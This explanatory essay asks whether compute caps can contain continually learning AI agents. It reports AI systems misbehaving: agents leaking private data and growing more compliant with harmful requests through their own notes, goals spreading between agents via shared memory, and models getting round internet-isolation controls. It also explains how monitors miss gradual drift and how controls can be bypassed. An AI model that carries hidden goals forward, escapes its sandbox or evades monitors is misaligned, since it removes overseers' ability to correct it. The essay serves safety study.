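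Chinese companies have improved their models by developing better methods, training on the answers of American models, and renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. Nobody has separated the effects of these three well enough to say how far a laboratory could get on its own chips and ideas. A laboratory that is short of chips can copy a competitor that has plenty, but if the same cap applied to every laboratory worldwide, none would have a more advanced model to copy, and the delay could be much longer than six or seven months.

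## Whether a cap contains a system that acts for itself

Slower progress gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't determine what happens if a capped system does things nobody asked for. Containment means limiting what a system can do or reach so that it can't cause harm, whatever its aims. Researchers discussed limited hardware as a way to contain AI systems years before governments considered compute caps.

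### Stunting and its dilemma

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "stunting" to mean deliberately running an AI on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or restricting the information it receives. Bostrom saw a dilemma, which John Danaher explains in a summary of the book for IEET, a think tank. An AI stunted too little may overcome its limits, but one stunted too much is just another "dumb" piece of software. Restricting information is just as hard to get right, because a very capable system allowed to learn only about peptide chemistry could still infer a great deal from facts that looked narrow.

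Continual learning makes the balance harder to keep. Stunting that was safe in January may be too weak by June if the system has learned to do more with the same hardware.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the same chapter, points out that stunting only stalls a system, since someone less careful can build an unrestricted one and overtake it. The guide compares stunting to slowing AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for a better solution. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a limited AI might help people reach a more stable situation.

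In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose numerical limits based on the human brain. They would allow a system no more operations per second than a brain performs, which Bostrom estimated at 10¹⁷ at most. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because a system could then keep its own copy of Wikipedia. They also suggest slow access to memory, a ban on the system rewriting its own code, and some human biases. For example, a system that underestimated how long its plans would take should be worse at planning a takeover.

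For the imaginary model with 30 billion active parameters, one of these limits is too strict and the other too loose. At two bytes per weight, the model needs at least 60 gigabytes, so the storage limit would forbid it altogether. Its five-hour training cycle averages 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about half the estimate for the brain, so the speed limit would let it keep learning at full speed.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy don't think hardware limits are enough. Evolution may not have made the brain an efficient computer, so software might achieve more than the brain does with the same number of operations. A system that thinks no faster than a person could still think much better, or it could buy extra computing power online. They also concede that general intelligence may be impossible under such strict limits.

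### What a cap can and cannot limit

Bostrom wrote that a system could surpass people by thinking faster, by combining many minds, or by thinking better. A cap on operations per second limits the first two together, because a developer must divide one allowance between running more copies and running each copy faster. A cap on training compute can also limit the size of each update to the weights.

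Neither cap removes abilities the model already has, such as finding flaws in software. Throttling it to a fifth of its speed turns a ten-minute job into a fifty-minute one. Ma and Forzani point out that a throttled system could instead keep up its pace by switching to a weaker model, which would reduce the threat. That seems likely for a customer service agent with a queue of callers, but it is less likely for a system pursuing a goal that can wait until next year.

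A cap does not change a model's goals. A model with a harmful goal performs the same number of operations per token as a harmless model of the same size and design, so a meter on the chip would give the same reading for both.

### Learning the wrong lesson from use

A model could have acceptable goals when it passes its safety tests and different ones six months later. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, discusses how this might happen. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, begins with developers losing control over how a model generalises, meaning what it learns from one situation and applies to others.

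A developer chooses the training tasks before release and can remove those that reward bad behaviour, but after release the model learns from whatever its users want done. The post compares this to the way jobs can change people. Those paid by billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople may get better at manipulating others. Learning a narrow lesson can also lead a model to behave badly much more broadly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict when this will happen.

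*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with a simulated personal assistant. Agents could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, but their weights stayed fixed. In all but one comparison, the agents that changed themselves completed more of the later tasks than otherwise identical agents that couldn't. They also made mistakes that the unchanging agents avoided, such as disclosing more private information than a task required. The researchers searched for sequences of tasks that would produce such failures, so the results don't show how often they would happen in ordinary use.

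Notes alone can make an agent much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave a coding agent notes on strategies drawn from its earlier work. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A limit on training compute would have prevented neither result, because neither involved training. A limit on all computation would slow this kind of change without preventing it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes simulations by Lam and colleagues in which an agent's behaviour changed significantly after roughly 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey treats only as an order of magnitude. An agent with 100 interactions a day would reach 1,000 in ten days, and an agent slowed to a fifth of that rate would take fifty. The slower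 agent would probably learn the same lessons if it had the same experiences.

A tight limit on memory might even make matters worse, because an agent with less room for notes has to shorten them more often. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's memory becomes less accurate as the agent repeatedly summarises it. For example, after several rounds of shortening, a note that a customer slightly prefers trains to planes might become a note that the customer refuses to fly.

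### Reflection on its own goals

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for when an agent comes to treat its old values as examples of a simpler, broader one. Some people do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total welfare. This can lead them to treat animals more kindly, but an extreme version could also justify killing people to end their suffering.

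Subramani and colleagues give several reasons why an agent might start to reflect on its values. Its instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless may conflict, so it has to decide which comes first. It may face a situation where nobody has said what people would want. It may change its mind about a basic question, such as what consciousness is, and then about what matters. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in the document that sets out Claude's values, because they hope a model will hold its values more firmly after examining them.

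Other researchers expect agents to reflect on how to reach their goals without questioning the goals themselves. Good training might also give a model values that survive such questioning. The series' fourth post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, takes both objections seriously and proposes experiments, such as giving a model conflicting goals and observing how it resolves the conflict. For now, the case rests mainly on arguments and comparisons with people.

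If agents do reflect in this way, limiting their compute will do little to stop them. The imaginary model would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to think through a question in 10,000 tokens. That would take 1.5 seconds on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or two and a half minutes at 1% of that speed. An agent that keeps notes needs to reach a conclusion only once, because it can reread its notes in every later session. As in Bostrom's dilemma, a cap strict enough to prevent a few minutes of reflection would also prevent most useful work.

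### Spread through shared memory

Agents that share a memory can pass goals to one another. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that dangerous goals may spread particularly well. An agent that seeks long-term influence has a reason to make later copies share its goal, whereas an agent that just likes neat tables does not. In 2025, he called the risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear example.

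*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with ordinary instructions would carry out an unwanted goal after reading the memory of an earlier agent, which had been given the goal but could not yet act on it. Across 11 models, this happened in 58% of runs when the earlier agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18% when they described only that agent's values. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work. The researchers had to supply the goals because current models don't generally pursue them. The experiment is good evidence that memory can carry a bad goal forward, but it doesn't show how likely a model is to develop one.

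Limiting the number of copies would reduce how many agents could pick up a goal at once. This could matter, since *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that successful violations spread quickly through groups of agents in its experiments. But even with only one agent running at a time, a goal can pass from today's session to next month's through a short note, which takes almost no computation to write or read.

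Das, Tay and colleagues also found that weaker models could pass goals to more capable ones. This complicates the case for waiting periods, which keep older models doing the research. A developer that later switched to a newer model would probably want to give it the old model's research notes, which might contain goals that the newer model could adopt.

### When the system is not on the capped chips

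A hardware cap limits an AI system only while the system runs on the capped chip. If the system can get work done on other chips, the cap covers only part of what it does. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). No one can therefore assume that a system will stay where its developer put it.

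To run elsewhere, a system needs suitable chips and either its own weights or another capable model, as well as an internet connection. Knowledge stored in notes is easier to move than knowledge stored in weights, because another copy of the same model can read the files. Subramani and colleagues consider this one way learning through text may be more dangerous than learning through weights, but they still prefer text overall because people can read it.

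If every AI chip had the same limit, a system would gain much less by moving to another chip. That is a strong reason to want an international rule. But according to the estimate Ansari relies on, such limits are still years away.

An open-weight model doesn't have to escape, because anyone can download the weights, run the model on private hardware, and let it keep learning. The model that rewrote its own weights in Fan and colleagues' experiment ran on one chip, and inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would have no reason to look for a system that small.

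Subramani and colleagues doubt that companies will soon release agents to the public whose updates are both unreadable and unbounded. An agent with unbounded updates can drift arbitrarily far from the version that testers examined. The researchers do expect open-source developers to release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is common. If those agents turned out to be much more capable, companies might feel pressure to follow. A ceiling on training would still help by limiting how capable models are when they are released.

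### Slowing a system to gain time

Ma and Forzani argue that throttling slows a threat and gives people time to investigate, even if it doesn't change the system's aims. Their chip also eases Bostrom's dilemma because it runs at full speed until it receives a signal, so the developer can have a useful system normally and a limited one when something looks wrong.

How much this helps depends on what happens during the extra time. Suppose an agent running at full speed starts taking 100 harmful actions an hour, a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each one, and people need two hours to respond to an alarm. On average, the monitor catches the agent after 100 actions. The agent then takes another 200 before anyone stops it, for a total of 300. At a fifth of full speed, it takes only 40 more after being caught, for a total of 140.

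The slower agent does less damage while people respond, but just as much before the alarm, because the monitor still has to see the same number of actions. A throttle triggered only by the alarm would also give a total of 140, without slowing the agent's ordinary work. A permanent cap does better only if people use the extra hours to check more carefully. If they raised the chance of catching each action to 5%, the total would fall to 60.

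Slowing an agent helps least when a single action does the damage. Even at a fifth of its speed, an agent can email a confidential file to the wrong person in a moment. Slowing also does little about gradual drift if nobody is looking for it. According to the survey that cites Lam and colleagues, drift may produce no detectable anomaly at any single step, so a monitor that judges one action at a time could miss all of it.

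#### Noticing that something is wrong

To catch drift, a developer has to check an agent's notes as well as its behaviour. Das, Tay and colleagues had an AI auditor check what agents wrote to memory. With the auditor, goals spread in 34% of runs instead of 71%, which is useful but far from containment. The SEABench researchers had some success reducing unsafe behaviour by monitoring an agent's written reasoning, with few false alarms. Monitors like these should run on separate chips from the agent, because a throttle on shared chips would slow both.

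#### Having someone who can act

Ma and Forzani's chip could take its signal from a trusted outside authority, but somebody has to decide who that authority is and when it may send the signal. If a possible false alarm slows down a service, its operator will want to override the slowdown. Bostrom expected this problem with "tripwires", which shut a project down when a system tries to break out, gains a new ability or shows a suspicious internal change. According to Danaher, Bostrom worried that developers would grow impatient with repeated interruptions and undermine the safeguard.

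OpenAI plans to centralise its incident response, and concludes that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be robust and independent of one another. A compute cap could be one of those controls, provided that whatever disables the monitor doesn't also disable the cap.

#### Going back to an earlier version

After people stop a system, they need a safe version to return to. Mallen notes that a developer can almost always reset an AI to its initial state, and could also delete its memory or go back to an earlier point in its training. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues for "circuit breakers" that would pause or reverse learning when monitors can no longer predict how a system will behave.

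Choosing the version is difficult. A developer that saved a model every five hours and kept each copy for 30 days would have 144 to choose from. If the model had started to drift 40 days earlier, all of them would contain some of the drift, so the developer would also need to have kept the original release.

Restoring the weights may not be enough either. When Das, Tay and colleagues removed the agents' memory tool, goals still passed through ordinary files in 11% of runs. The developer would also have to restore the notes and clean up shared files. It should practise this on a working system, so that it doesn't discover during an emergency that customers depend on the files it has deleted.
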